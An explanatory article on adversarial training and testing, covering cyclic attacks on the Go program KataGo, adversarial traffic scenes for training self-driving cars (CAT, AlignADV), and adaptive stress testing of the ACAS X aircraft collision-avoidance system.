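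This cyclic attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100 graphics processor). Wang and colleagues estimate that this was 14% of KataGo's own training compute, while Tseng and colleagues, who estimate a higher total for KataGo, estimate 10%.

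The adversary beats KataGo, which beats any human professional, but the adversary loses to amateurs. This cycle involves a program far beyond human level, although some researchers had expected such cycles to fade as players of a game like Go became more skilled.

Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, so the weakness was not unique to KataGo. One member of Wang's team, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a professional almost certain to win.

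### Three defences

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from hand-made positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network at only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the network at 4,096 visits with a slightly different cyclic attack.

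Tseng and colleagues tested two defences of their own and later versions of this defence, which had more than twice as much training on such positions. One of their own defences alternated between training the defender and training the adversary, as robust adversarial reinforcement learning does, but with much longer turns. It ran for nine rounds, starting from the original KataGo and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its win rate against that adversary stopped rising. The adversary then trained until it won most games at a chosen level of search or used up its computing budget. No defender trained against the adversary from the ninth round, so it served only as a test.

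Their other defence changed the network's design. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn to judge a group's safety using local patterns, and that this might fail on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it reached the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits.

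The table shows how often each adversary won. The last column gives each adversary's total training compute, including that of any earlier adversary it started from, as a percentage of the defender's.

| Defender | Adversary | Defender's visits | Adversary's wins | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
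| | New cyclic attack | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Larger cyclic attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | Larger cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| | Ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| | Fresh adversary | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
| | Fresh adversary | 4,096 | 4% | under 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained original | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

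The gift attack was a new kind of failure in which the adversary led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, then used a rule against repeating positions to stop KataGo from recapturing. Wu added examples of this attack and the new cyclic attack to KataGo's training. By May 2024, the gift attack had stopped working, and the cyclic attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. But Tseng and colleagues needed only 293 more GPU-days to turn an older adversary into the one that uses the larger cyclic attack. That is less than 1% of the defender's training compute, so an attacker who already has one adversary can adapt it with relatively little compute.

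The fresh adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round defender had never played the defenders from earlier rounds. It started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, but still learned a cyclic attack. The "under 5%" figure counts all of KataGo's original training as part of the defender's compute. The fresh adversary used about 21% as much compute as the hardening alone, which took roughly 6,600 GPU-days, including training the original adversary.

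The transformer result is evidence about what causes the weakness, but little evidence about how much compute an attack needs. The adversary's total compute was more than four times the defender's, mostly because the original adversary had already taken a lot of compute to train. Without any retraining, that original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, even though it is a weak player that had never faced a program of this design. So the convolutional design cannot be the only cause of the weakness, although Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid it.

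### What the defences achieved

Training a defender to stop a known attack took little compute, between 8 and 85 GPU-days per round. In each of the nine rounds, the defender soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it trained with, and it generally beat the earlier adversaries too. The defenders rarely reached 100%, even though these adversaries play Go badly.

New attacks took more compute when the defender searched deeply. The original adversary had quickly learned to win against high levels of search. The fresh adversary's progress stalled after 1,401 GPU-days, with it winning only 4% of games when the defender searched with 4,096 visits. A second fresh adversary, which opens the game by passing several times, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

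The nine rounds did little to slow an attacker when the defender used less search. The fresh adversary won over 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the original KataGo. The fresh adversary failed at high search, but that doesn't prove the defender was safe there, since the ninth-round adversary won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. The original adversary also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly improved, so an adversary that has stalled may still be close to finding an attack.

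The nine-round defender gained partial protection but became weaker in ordinary play. The original KataGo won 66% of games against it when both used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues had accepted in advance that the defender might lose some strength. They had also switched off several features of KataGo's normal training to keep the experiment simple, which may explain part of the decline.

None of the defended programs passed Tseng and colleagues' test, which requires a program to avoid game-losing mistakes that a human would avoid. An amateur who knows the rules well can defend against all of these attacks almost every time. Against the cyclic ones, capturing the small group inside the ring is usually enough.

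### Why the defence did not generalize

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. An agent whose only opponent has the same strength and reasons in the same way may explore too little. It may then learn to judge whether groups are safe in a way that works in ordinary games but fails on rings. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Programs of different designs share the weakness, and self-play is one of the things those programs have in common. The researchers do not rule out a more general problem with deep learning.

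The attacks from the nine rounds also show how narrowly the defender learned. All of them used a ring, but the small group inside it changed in size, shape and position from round to round. A person who can beat one version can beat them all, but the defender had to learn each variation almost separately, even after many games in which recognizing a ring decided the result.

Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the error by comparing the internal signals of KataGo's network on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring. The signals were similar in the earlier layers, but a few diverged sharply at layer 26. Training on cyclic positions changed the same signals in a similar way. This suggests that the training altered how the network handles rings, but it does not explain why the change did not extend to new variations.

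More recent work tests whether a network has learned a game's rules at all. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) attacks models trained to predict the next move from a sequence of moves. In its most direct attack, the adversary plays the legal move that makes the model most likely to reply with an illegal one. In another, the adversary looks for legal moves that cause the largest errors when a separate program uses the model's internal signals to work out the board position. The paper uses these attacks to test models, not to train them, but the attacks could help distinguish a model that tracks the board from one that has only learned common patterns.

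The nine rounds may have included too few kinds of attack. Training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times as much as training the defenders, so Tseng and colleagues could not run many rounds. In rounds five, six and eight, the adversary learned slowly and did poorly even against a defender with as few as 16 visits, and they question whether a defender learns much from such a weak opponent. Each adversary was also trained starting from the previous one, which probably kept the attacks similar. AlphaStar's main exploiters, by contrast, were repeatedly reset to their starting point to search again.

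Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might still make a Go program fully robust, and they propose looking for more efficient ways to generate them. They also suggest training against populations of opponents, as AlphaStar did, or updating the defender while attackers are still learning to beat it. They did not test these ideas on KataGo.

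## Does it make self-driving cars safer?

In simulation, cars trained against an adversary crash less often, though the improvement varies a lot between studies. The adversary has to make traffic dangerous but still believable, so it needs tighter limits than a Go opponent, for whom any legal move is fair. A driver determined to hit another car often can, and a car trained only against such drivers would learn little about ordinary traffic.

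Researchers often start from recorded traffic. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, from the robotaxi company Waymo, contains road maps and the paths that real vehicles took. A simulator can replay a recorded scene with the defender in place of one of the cars. The adversary then changes another vehicle's path. A car that originally stayed in its lane might cut in front of the defender, which has to brake or give way.

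### Ways to make traffic dangerous

Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, sort the methods for doing this into trajectory optimization, reinforcement learning and generative models.

Trajectory optimization treats a vehicle's path as a list of numbers and adjusts them until the path leads to a crash. This is usually fast, and it keeps the motion physically realistic. Some versions calculate a gradient, as attacks on image classifiers do. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, point out that this calculation has to pass through the vehicle's physics and the defender's reactions, which may not be possible when the defender learns by trial and error. (They are a different team from those that studied linear-quadratic games and false sensor readings.)

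Reinforcement learning gives the other vehicle its own policy. The vehicle can respond when the defender swerves and can learn complicated attacks, but it needs crashes to learn from. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a network to control the eight vehicles nearest to a simulated car on a three-lane highway. Ten times a second, each vehicle could change lanes or choose one of 31 accelerations. The network earned 20 points for a crash and nothing otherwise.

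Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress on this task. The network learned only when Feng and colleagues discarded the 99.3% of moments at which no manoeuvre was likely to matter. This applies Liu and Feng's argument that such moments add little but noise. In one attack the network found, three vehicles boxed the car in. One cut in from the front right, another moved over from the rear left, and the third sped up from the rear right.

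Generative models learn from recorded traffic to produce new scenes, which researchers steer towards accidents. Mei and colleagues say these models produce the most realistic traffic and give good control over what happens in it.

The categories overlap. STRIVE, for example, uses optimization but searches only among paths that a generative model has learned to produce. Mei and colleagues object that, across all the categories, the adversary usually tries to make a crash as likely as possible and may create one that no driver could avoid.

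### How CAT chooses a path

Zhang and colleagues' method, closed-loop adversarial training (CAT), is fast enough to build a new attack before each training episode. It breaks the probability of a crash scene into three parts that are easier to estimate:

P(both paths | crash) ∝ P(adversary's path) × P(defender's path | adversary's path) × P(crash | both paths).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The probabilities of the paths also depend on the map and the first second of traffic, but the last term depends only on the two paths.

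- The adversary's path. A network trained to forecast traffic proposes 32 paths for the other vehicle over the next eight seconds, with a probability for each. Unlikely paths get low scores, which keeps the attack believable.
- The defender's path. CAT uses the defender's last five runs in the same scene and gives more weight to those that its policy was more likely to produce.
- The crash. If the outlines of the two vehicles first overlap at time step k, CAT sets this term to 0.99ᵏ, because forecasts become less certain further ahead. If they never overlap, the term is 0.

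For each proposed path, CAT multiplies the three terms and adds up the results over the five runs. Suppose the runs count equally and every crash happens at step 30, where 0.99³⁰ is about 0.74. Three invented paths would score as follows.

| Other vehicle's path | Forecast probability | Runs in which it hits the defender | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifts towards the defender's lane | 0.30 | 1 of 5 | 0.044 |
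| Cuts in sharply | 0.10 | 4 of 5 | 0.059 |
| Swerves across the whole road | 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0.0007 |

CAT would choose the sharp cut-in over the swerve because real drivers almost never swerve that way, even though the swerve would hit the defender every time. The forecast probability thus acts as a soft attack budget.

Training repeats this choice in a loop:

1. Draw a recorded scene at random.
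2. Score the 32 paths against the defender's recent runs and pick the highest.
3. Run the defender in the altered scene and update its policy.
4. Store the run, so that the next attack on this scene is aimed at the defender's latest behaviour.

The second step takes a shortcut by using stored runs from episodes in which the other vehicle may have taken a different path, so the defender may see the new attack coming and avoid it. The attacking vehicle can't adjust, because its path is fixed before the episode starts. Only one vehicle attacks in each scene, which Zhang and colleagues justify by noting that most accidents involve two road users.

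They measured how often the attacks caused a crash in 100 test scenes. The table shows results for three drivers, none of which was learning during the tests. The first repeats the recorded car's path, the second follows simple hand-written rules, and the third is a network trained by reinforcement learning. M2I is a model that forecasts how vehicles interact, and they adapted it to generate attacks.

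| Attack | Recorded path | Rule-based driver | Trained driver | Time per scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 34% | 14% | |
| M2I | 47% | 41% | 19% | 0.4 s |
| STRIVE | 85% | 82% | 66% | 153 s |
| CAT | 91% | 86% | 69% | 3.3 s |

CAT was slightly more effective than STRIVE and about 46 times faster. Preparing 1,000 scenes would take about 43 hours with STRIVE and less than one with CAT. Some drivers crashed even in unaltered scenes, probably because the recorded vehicles follow their old paths and don't brake for a car that behaves differently from the original.

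### How much safer the trained drivers were

Zhang and colleagues trained drivers on 400 scenes and tested them on 100 others. The drivers earned reward for progress towards their destination and lost reward for crashing. The first group trained on unaltered recordings, the second against attacks that followed hand-written rules, the third against attacks generated before training and aimed at the recorded car's path, and the fourth with CAT. For the altered test scenes, CAT generated new attacks against each trained driver. Completion is the average share of the route that a driver covered.

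| Training | Crashes, unaltered | Completion, unaltered | Crashes, altered | Completion, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 19.9% | 72.9% | 43.3% | 63.5% |
| Rule-based attacks | 15.6% | 62.4% | 30.3% | 56.7% |
| Attacks prepared in advance | 17.2% | 68.9% | 37.0% | 63.5% |
| CAT | 13.4% | 72.5% | 28.2% | 67.6% |

CAT cut crashes by about a third in both altered and unaltered scenes, with almost no loss of progress in unaltered traffic. It also worked better than training on attacks prepared in advance, which supports updating the adversary as the defender improves. The unaltered scenes are better evidence of a general improvement, because the attacks in the altered scenes came from the same generator that CAT's drivers had trained against.

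Later tests found smaller gains. *Lamarck's Driving School* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared CAT with training on recordings, using scenes from Waymo and nuScenes, a second driving dataset. Mei and colleagues also included CAT in their experiments. The table shows crash rates.

| Test | Scenes | Recordings only | CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Waymo, unaltered | 19.9% | 13.4% |
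| Mei and colleagues | Waymo, unaltered | 18.7% | 16.0% |
| Ye and colleagues | Waymo, unaltered | 18.2% | 16.2% |
| Ye and colleagues | nuScenes, unaltered | 22.2% | 20.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Waymo, altered | 43.3% | 28.2% |
| Mei and colleagues | Waymo, altered | 40.3% | 35.8% |

In the later tests, CAT lowered the crash rate in unaltered scenes by two to three percentage points, not much more than the variation between training runs. Both teams that ran these tests were presenting their own methods, so they had less reason to get the best results from CAT. The teams also share a member. Still, the effect was in the same direction in all the comparisons.

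A gain of this size may not require an adversary. Ye and colleagues also trained drivers on a simple curriculum that moved from easy scenes to hard ones. These drivers crashed in 15.2% of the Waymo scenes, slightly less often than CAT's, but in 22.9% of the nuScenes scenes.

Their own method searched for the best mixture of scenes at each point in training. They trained drivers on competing mixtures, kept the mixtures that produced the best drivers, and started the next generation from what those drivers had learned. The pool contained 400 recorded scenes, 1,510 variations on them and 658 attacks made by CAT. The winning sequence moved from dense traffic to smooth driving, fast interactions, awkward road layouts, safe distances and finally calm traffic, so it did not become steadily more dangerous.

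Ye and colleagues turned this sequence into a fixed training plan. Drivers trained on it crashed in 13.2% of the Waymo scenes, but on nuScenes they crashed in 21.9%, slightly more often than CAT's drivers. Adversarial scenes may therefore work better as one part of training than as the main part.

All of these crash rates are far higher than in real driving. Feng and colleagues put the rate for average American drivers at about 1.9 crashes per million miles, while CAT's drivers crashed in more than one in eight scenes, each nine seconds long. Zhang and colleagues chose scenes with complicated interactions, and the recorded traffic could not react to the defender. The figures are useful for comparing training methods, but they are weak evidence of how often such a car would crash on a real road.

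### Why unsolvable scenes make a driver timid

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, training against rule-based attacks reduced crashes but also made drivers complete 10 percentage points less of their route in ordinary traffic. Because a crash ends the run, fewer crashes should normally raise completion. A fall in both suggests that the drivers became too cautious and avoided crashes by driving less.

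For example, suppose merging into traffic earns a driver 10 points, a crash loses 20, and waiting earns nothing. If 5% of merges end in a crash, merging is worth 10 − 20 × 0.05 = 9 points on average, so the driver merges. If an adversary makes 60% of merges end in a crash that nobody could avoid, merging is worth −2 points on average, and the driver learns to wait. If the crashes were avoidable, the driver could learn to merge and brake in time, and merging would become worthwhile again.

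Training on unsolvable scenes, where the driver cannot avoid a crash, teaches it only to stay away from traffic, not how to handle danger. The driver will also avoid traffic on ordinary roads if it cannot tell an attacker from a normal car until it is too late.

An adversary that drives like a person can still cause a crash that the other driver cannot avoid, because people do sometimes swing into the side of a car in the next lane or hit one from behind. Mei and colleagues therefore distinguish between a plausible attack, which a real driver might carry out, and a solvable one, which leaves the defender a way to avoid the crash.

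### AlignADV

Their method, AlignADV, which they published as a preprint in June 2026, adds this requirement to the adversary's task. The adversary looks for the altered scene φ′ that gives the current driver π the lowest return J, on the condition that some policy could get through it safely:

minimize J(π, φ′), subject to max over all policies π′ of J(π′, φ′) ≥ δ.

Here δ is the lowest return that counts as safe. Nobody can check every possible policy, so Mei and colleagues use a single expert driver that follows hand-written rules and is given the upcoming movements of every other vehicle. It brakes if it predicts a collision from the front or side, and accelerates if a car is about to hit it from behind and the road ahead is clear. A scene counts as solvable if the expert avoids a crash and completes at least 85% of the route.

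This test can be wrong in both directions. The expert may escape only because it has information about the future that a real driver lacks. It also follows its lane and has no rule for swerving, so it may fail in scenes that a driver could survive by steering away.

AlignADV starts with the same forecasting network as CAT and retrains it to propose solvable paths. For each recorded scene, the expert drives against 32 proposed paths. The program then pairs a path that the expert survived with one that it did not. If the expert fails against all 32, the program prefers paths that let it get further, and if the expert survives them all, the scene is left out. The network learns from these pairs by direct preference optimization, a method that researchers developed for language models. The loss for each pair is

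−log σ( β [ log(p₁/q₁) − log(p₂/q₂) ] ),

where p₁ and p₂ are the network's probabilities for the solvable and the unsolvable path, q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities it gave them before retraining, σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the solvable path becomes more likely relative to the unsolvable one.

Retraining reduced the number of unsolvable paths from 606 to 20, or from about 4% of proposed paths to 0.1%. The remaining attacks were about as dangerous as before, with vehicles still coming within 0.58 seconds of a collision on average. Before retraining, unsolvable paths probably made up more than 4% of the attacks that drivers actually faced, because CAT picks the most dangerous of its 32 proposals.

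The other part of AlignADV selects the scenes the driver practises on. It predicts the driver's chance of success, p, in each scene and picks scenes with probability proportional to 1 − p. If p is 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 in three scenes, they make up about 7%, 33% and 60% of training. The paper calls this approach learnability-guided, but it differs from the learnability score p(1 − p), which gives low priority to scenes the driver nearly always fails. AlignADV gives those scenes the highest priority, which makes sense only if almost all of them are solvable.

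Running the driver in every scene to measure p would take too long, so a separate network predicts it. One input is what Mei and colleagues call a behavioural fingerprint, a record of how the driver steers and accelerates in 149 standard situations. The network also receives the actions the driver would now take at key moments from its last run in the scene, along with several estimates of how well those actions would turn out. It predicted success or failure correctly 73% of the time. In the tenth of cases it rated most likely to end in failure, the driver failed 88.5% of the time.

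Training starts with unaltered scenes. The chance that the program generates a new attack rises steadily to 90% by the halfway point and then stays there. The table compares drivers after a million training steps.

| Training scenes | How the program picks them | Crashes, unaltered | Completion, unaltered | Crashes, altered | Completion, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | at random | 18.7% | 73.7% | 40.3% | 65.8% |
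| CAT | at random | 16.0% | 75.7% | 35.8% | 67.7% |
| Solvable attacks | at random | 14.8% | 77.8% | 33.3% | 70.1% |
| Solvable attacks | by a fixed difficulty score | 14.7% | 74.5% | 35.5% | 66.2% |
| Solvable attacks | by past results | 14.9% | 77.1% | 35.0% | 69.2% |
| Solvable attacks | by predicted ability | 11.8% | 79.3% | 31.4% | 71.7% |

Switching from CAT to solvable attacks reduced crashes and raised completion, consistent with the argument about timid driving. In unaltered scenes, however, the difference in crashes was smaller than the variation between training runs, and predicting the driver's ability brought a clearer improvement. Picking scenes by a fixed difficulty score was no better than picking them at random, probably because a scene that is hard for a beginner may be easy later.

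AlignADV's most prominent result is that it needed up to 40.6% fewer training steps than CAT. Its drivers' crash rate in unaltered scenes fell below 16% after about 564,000 steps, compared with 950,000 for CAT. The size of this reduction depends heavily on the chosen target. CAT's final crash rate was 15.95%, so it only just reached the 16% target, near the end of training. When the target was a crash rate below 36% in altered scenes, the reduction was 30.9%. The step counts also exclude the preparation, which includes running the expert against thousands of paths and training the network that predicts success.

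### Testing without distorting the crash rate

A carmaker also needs to know how often a finished car would crash in normal traffic. Crash counts from tests against an adversary don't measure this, because the adversary makes dangerous events far more common than they normally are. Feng and colleagues trained other vehicles to provoke failures in a way that still allows an unbiased estimate of the normal crash rate.

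In their simulator, the other vehicles normally behave as real drivers did in large sets of recordings. At certain moments, one of them may carry out a dangerous manoeuvre, with a probability set by a neural network. As in other rare-event tests, the method weights each crash by the manoeuvre's natural probability divided by its probability in the test.

Suppose real drivers make a certain dangerous lane change in 0.0001 of runs, and the test makes it happen in 0.1 of them. Each crash it causes in the test counts as 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001 of a crash. If the tester sees 50 such crashes in 1,000 runs, the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.001/1,000 = 0.00005, or one crash in 20,000 runs. A direct calculation gives the same rate, since the lane change occurred in about 100 of the test runs and led to a crash in half of them, and half of 0.0001 is 0.00005. In ordinary traffic, a tester would need about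 a million runs to see 50 crashes.

If a run contains several such choices, the method multiplies their weights. A run without the dangerous lane change has a weight of 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11, because such runs are slightly rarer in the test than in reality. A single crash in one of these runs would raise the estimate from 0.00005 to about 0.0012. The estimate is correct on average over many tests, but it can be far too low in any one test if the vehicles rarely produce an important kind of crash.

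For this reason, Feng and colleagues reward the vehicles for making the estimate more precise, rather than for causing crashes, as they would an ordinary adversary. A crash brings a penalty that grows with its weight, so the network learns to produce the most natural kinds of crash more often, which lowers their weights.

This reward can mislead the network if the network gathers its own training data. If its policy misses a manoeuvre that would probably cause a crash, the network never finds that crash. It may also learn to leave out crashes that are hard to evaluate. When Feng and colleagues trained the network this way, it caused more crashes as training went on, but the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. They therefore gathered the data with a fixed policy that attempted the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time.

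The researchers checked the method against about 234 million simulated runs in natural traffic on a two-lane highway. The car crashed in about 1 in 6 million of these runs, and in about 1 in 300 runs with the trained vehicles present. After weighting, the two crash-rate estimates agreed within their margins of error, both overall and for each type of crash. To bring the margin of error down to 30% of the estimate, ordinary testing needed 190 million runs of 400 metres, while the new method needed 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. The reduction ranged from about 900 to 2,300 times on other highways and over longer distances, and was about 2,400 times at a simulated German roundabout.

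Feng and colleagues then tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware, among virtual vehicles on two tracks in Michigan. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban one. They estimate that ordinary testing would have needed 25 million tests for the highway track and 21 million for the urban one.

These savings of more than 100,000 times cannot be compared with those from the simulator, because the track trials used simpler models of how the other vehicles drive. Feng and colleagues made this change because the trials would have taken around 10,000 laps with realistic traffic. The crash rates they measured apply to the simplified traffic. The car also received the positions of the virtual vehicles by radio, so the trials tested its decisions but not its ability to detect other cars with its own sensors.

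Even with realistic traffic, the estimate is accurate only if the model of natural driving is. If real drivers made the dangerous lane change twice as often as the model assumes, the true rate of those crashes would be twice the estimate. The method also covered only other vehicles and the shape of the road, and left out hazards such as bad weather.

### From the test track to public roads

Feng and colleagues suggested that the near misses from their tests could also help to train cars. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) describes later work in which some of the same researchers used them for training. Henry Liu, who directs the university's Mcity test track, says that when engineers train a car to fix one problem, another often appears, which he calls the "seesaw problem". Engineers usually respond by adding more crash data. Liu's team also added near misses,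 which are about a thousand times more common than crashes in simulated tests.

The university reports a 90% improvement in the car's safety performance at Mcity, but its announcement does not give crash counts or explain what the figure measures. The university attributes the improvement to the choice of training data and does not mention an adversary, so the result is better evidence for training on dangerous situations than for using an opponent to find them.

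Companies disclose little about whether they train against adversaries. When Feng and colleagues wrote their paper, they considered California's disengagement reports arguably the only public figures that covered different companies' cars. These reports count how often the automated system stopped driving or a person took over. In 2021, this happened about once every 50,000 miles for the best systems. The reports do not show how a company trained its software, and critics consider them biased even as a measure of safety.

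Waymo's 2026 world model, which simulates driving, can generate rare scenes. This would count as adversarial training only if a program learned from the current driving software's failures which scenes to generate, and the software then trained on them. It is unclear whether Waymo does this. An engineer could instead request the scenes, or a program could draw them at random.

None of these studies links adversarial training to fewer crashes on public roads. CAT and AlignADV have only been tested in simulation, and the Michigan researchers' physical trials took place on closed tracks. Suppose adversarial training halved the crash rate of a car that otherwise crashed as often as an average American driver. A company would still have to drive about 24 million miles with each version of the software, on similar roads and in similar conditions, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

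## What has it found and fixed in aircraft systems?

Aviation researchers have mostly used adversaries for testing, and the best-documented case is collision-avoidance software for airliners. Large passenger aircraft must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb, descend or level off about 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the current rate of mid-air collisions for jet airliners at about one per 650 million flight hours, so ordinary flights provide almost no data on how the remaining failures happen.

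TCAS follows hand-written rules, which cause many unnecessary alerts in busy airspace and are hard to change without side effects. Its intended successor, ACAS X, uses a table that scores each possible instruction in each situation. Engineers compute the table in advance by working backwards from a collision, assuming that the other aircraft accelerates at random. This calculation includes no adversary. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) used one afterwards to search ACAS X prototypes for failures while the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was still developing the system.

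### How adaptive stress testing works

Adaptive stress testing puts the system in a simulator and lets an adversary control things that would otherwise be random, such as wind, sensor noise or the movements of other aircraft. The adversary does not need to know how the system works inside, which mattered for ACAS X because the FAA supplied the prototypes as compiled programs with hidden internal state.

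Lee and colleagues' adversary therefore acted indirectly, by choosing seeds. A seed is a number that determines what a simulator's random number generator produces next. The search for a failure in one encounter went as follows:

1. Reset the aircraft to their starting positions.
2. Let the adversary pick a seed. The simulator uses it to draw the pilots' next manoeuvres from a statistical model of real traffic, then moves the aircraft forward by one second.
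3. Record how likely those manoeuvres were, how close the aircraft came and whether the run ended in a failure.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is a failure or 50 steps have passed.
5. Add up the adversary's reward, update the estimates of which choices lead to high rewards, and start again.

The adversary used Monte Carlo tree search, which revisits promising sequences of seeds more often but keeps trying new ones. After 2,000 runs, it output the sequence with the highest reward. Engineers can replay that sequence to reproduce the failure exactly.

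The reward has three parts:

- log ρ for each step before the end, where ρ is the likelihood of the manoeuvres in that step
- R if the run ends in a failure, where R is a constant of zero or more
- −d if the run ends without a failure, where d is the shortest distance between the aircraft.

Adding the logarithms of likelihoods is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods, so the sum of the log ρ terms measures how likely the whole path was. If R is 0 and an encounter lasts three steps, three invented paths would score as follows.

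| Path | Likelihood of each step | Outcome | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual turn towards the other aircraft | 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | failure | −4.6 |
| Sudden dive towards it | 0.5, 0.01, 0.01 | failure | −9.9 |
| Straight flight | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | miss by 400 feet | −402.1 |

The distance penalty first pushes the adversary towards a failure. Among failures, the adversary then selects the gradual turn over the dive because the turn is 200 times as likely. Likelihood therefore acts as a soft limit on the adversary, much as the forecast probability does in closed-loop adversarial training for cars.

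### Why look for the most likely failure?

An adversary that optimizes only for the worst outcome can nearly always find a failure, but that failure may be too rare to be worth fixing. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the wrong lane at the last moment.

Engineers have to weigh each possible fix against its drawbacks. ACAS X could guard against sudden dives by alerting pilots earlier, but it would then interrupt many flights that were never in danger. Whether earlier alerts are worthwhile depends on how often pilots dive like this. Lee and colleagues' reward therefore ignores how severe a failure is. Once the adversary has found a failure, the reward only increases if it finds a more likely one.

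Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, add that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the probability of every other single path to failure. This does not limit the total risk, since a million equally likely paths, each with a chance of one in a billion, would together have a chance of about one in a thousand. The limit holds only if the search has found the most likely failure, and Koren and colleagues warn that the search can settle on a less likely one. The method also needs accurate models of everyone involved.

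As in traffic, a likely failure may be unavoidable. In some positions, neither climbing nor descending can prevent a collision, and the ACAS X table then recommends doing nothing.

### Near collisions in ACAS X

Lee and colleagues counted it as a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically, which aviation authorities call a near mid-air collision. Every aircraft carried the ACAS X prototype, with noise-free sensors. The simulated pilots obeyed every instruction, after a delay of five seconds for the first in an encounter and three seconds for later ones. The adversary controlled how they flew the rest of the time.

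The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, while random sampling found none in the same computing time. The 18 in 100 figure doesn't measure how often near collisions would normally happen, because the search looks for them and Lee and colleagues chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble.

Many of the failures depended on the pilots' delay in responding. In one, ACAS X told the pilot of the higher aircraft to climb. Before the pilot reacted, the aircraft crossed in altitude, so the climb began from below and brought them closer. ACAS X then reversed its instruction, but too late. In other encounters, a pilot flew hard in the wrong direction for the five seconds before obeying, or an aircraft in level flight suddenly climbed or dived towards another as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues consider the sudden manoeuvres even rarer than their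 model implies, because the simulator left out the earlier warnings that make pilots aware of nearby traffic.

With three aircraft, the search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters, and one kind of near collision pointed to a fault in the system's logic. ACAS X units coordinate in pairs, in which one sends the other a message not to climb or not to descend. An aircraft that receives contradictory messages from two others normally stays level while they fly around it. In these encounters, all three aircraft received contradictory messages and the same instruction, so they converged without gaining vertical separation.

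The simulator's likelihood estimates helped to identify which three-aircraft failures deserved attention. One example of the coordination fault was nearly six billion times as likely as an encounter in which one aircraft was trapped between two others. Lee and colleagues doubted that the trapped aircraft had any good way out. The comparison is rough because the encounters started from an artificial arrangement, with all the aircraft heading towards the same point.

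### Failures in one system but not the other

A new system can be safer overall and still fail where the old one succeeded. To find such cases, Lee and colleagues ran two copies of the simulator side by side, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, and fed both the same seeds. The adversary's reward in this differential version is

(result for ACAS X) − (result for TCAS) + (log-likelihood of both paths),

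where a result is R for a failure and −d otherwise. The adversary earns most when ACAS X fails and TCAS keeps the aircraft far apart.

Comparing against TCAS also offers some protection against cases where no system could avoid a collision, much like the second agent in PAIRED. If TCAS avoids the collision, it was probably avoidable. The evidence is imperfect because the same seed can produce different manoeuvres once the two systems give different instructions.

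Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best paths from each. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 contained a near collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS, and they came from only ten encounters. In one example, an aircraft turned while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. TCAS resolved the conflict by alerting both pilots earlier. ACAS X waits longer, which helps it avoid unnecessary alerts, but in this case it left too little time.

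When the researchers swapped the roles of the two systems, they found 39 near collisions from 22 encounters. In one, TCAS gave its instructions just as the aircraft crossed in altitude, then reversed them. Because of the pilots' delay, the aircraft crossed twice more and nearly collided on the last crossing.

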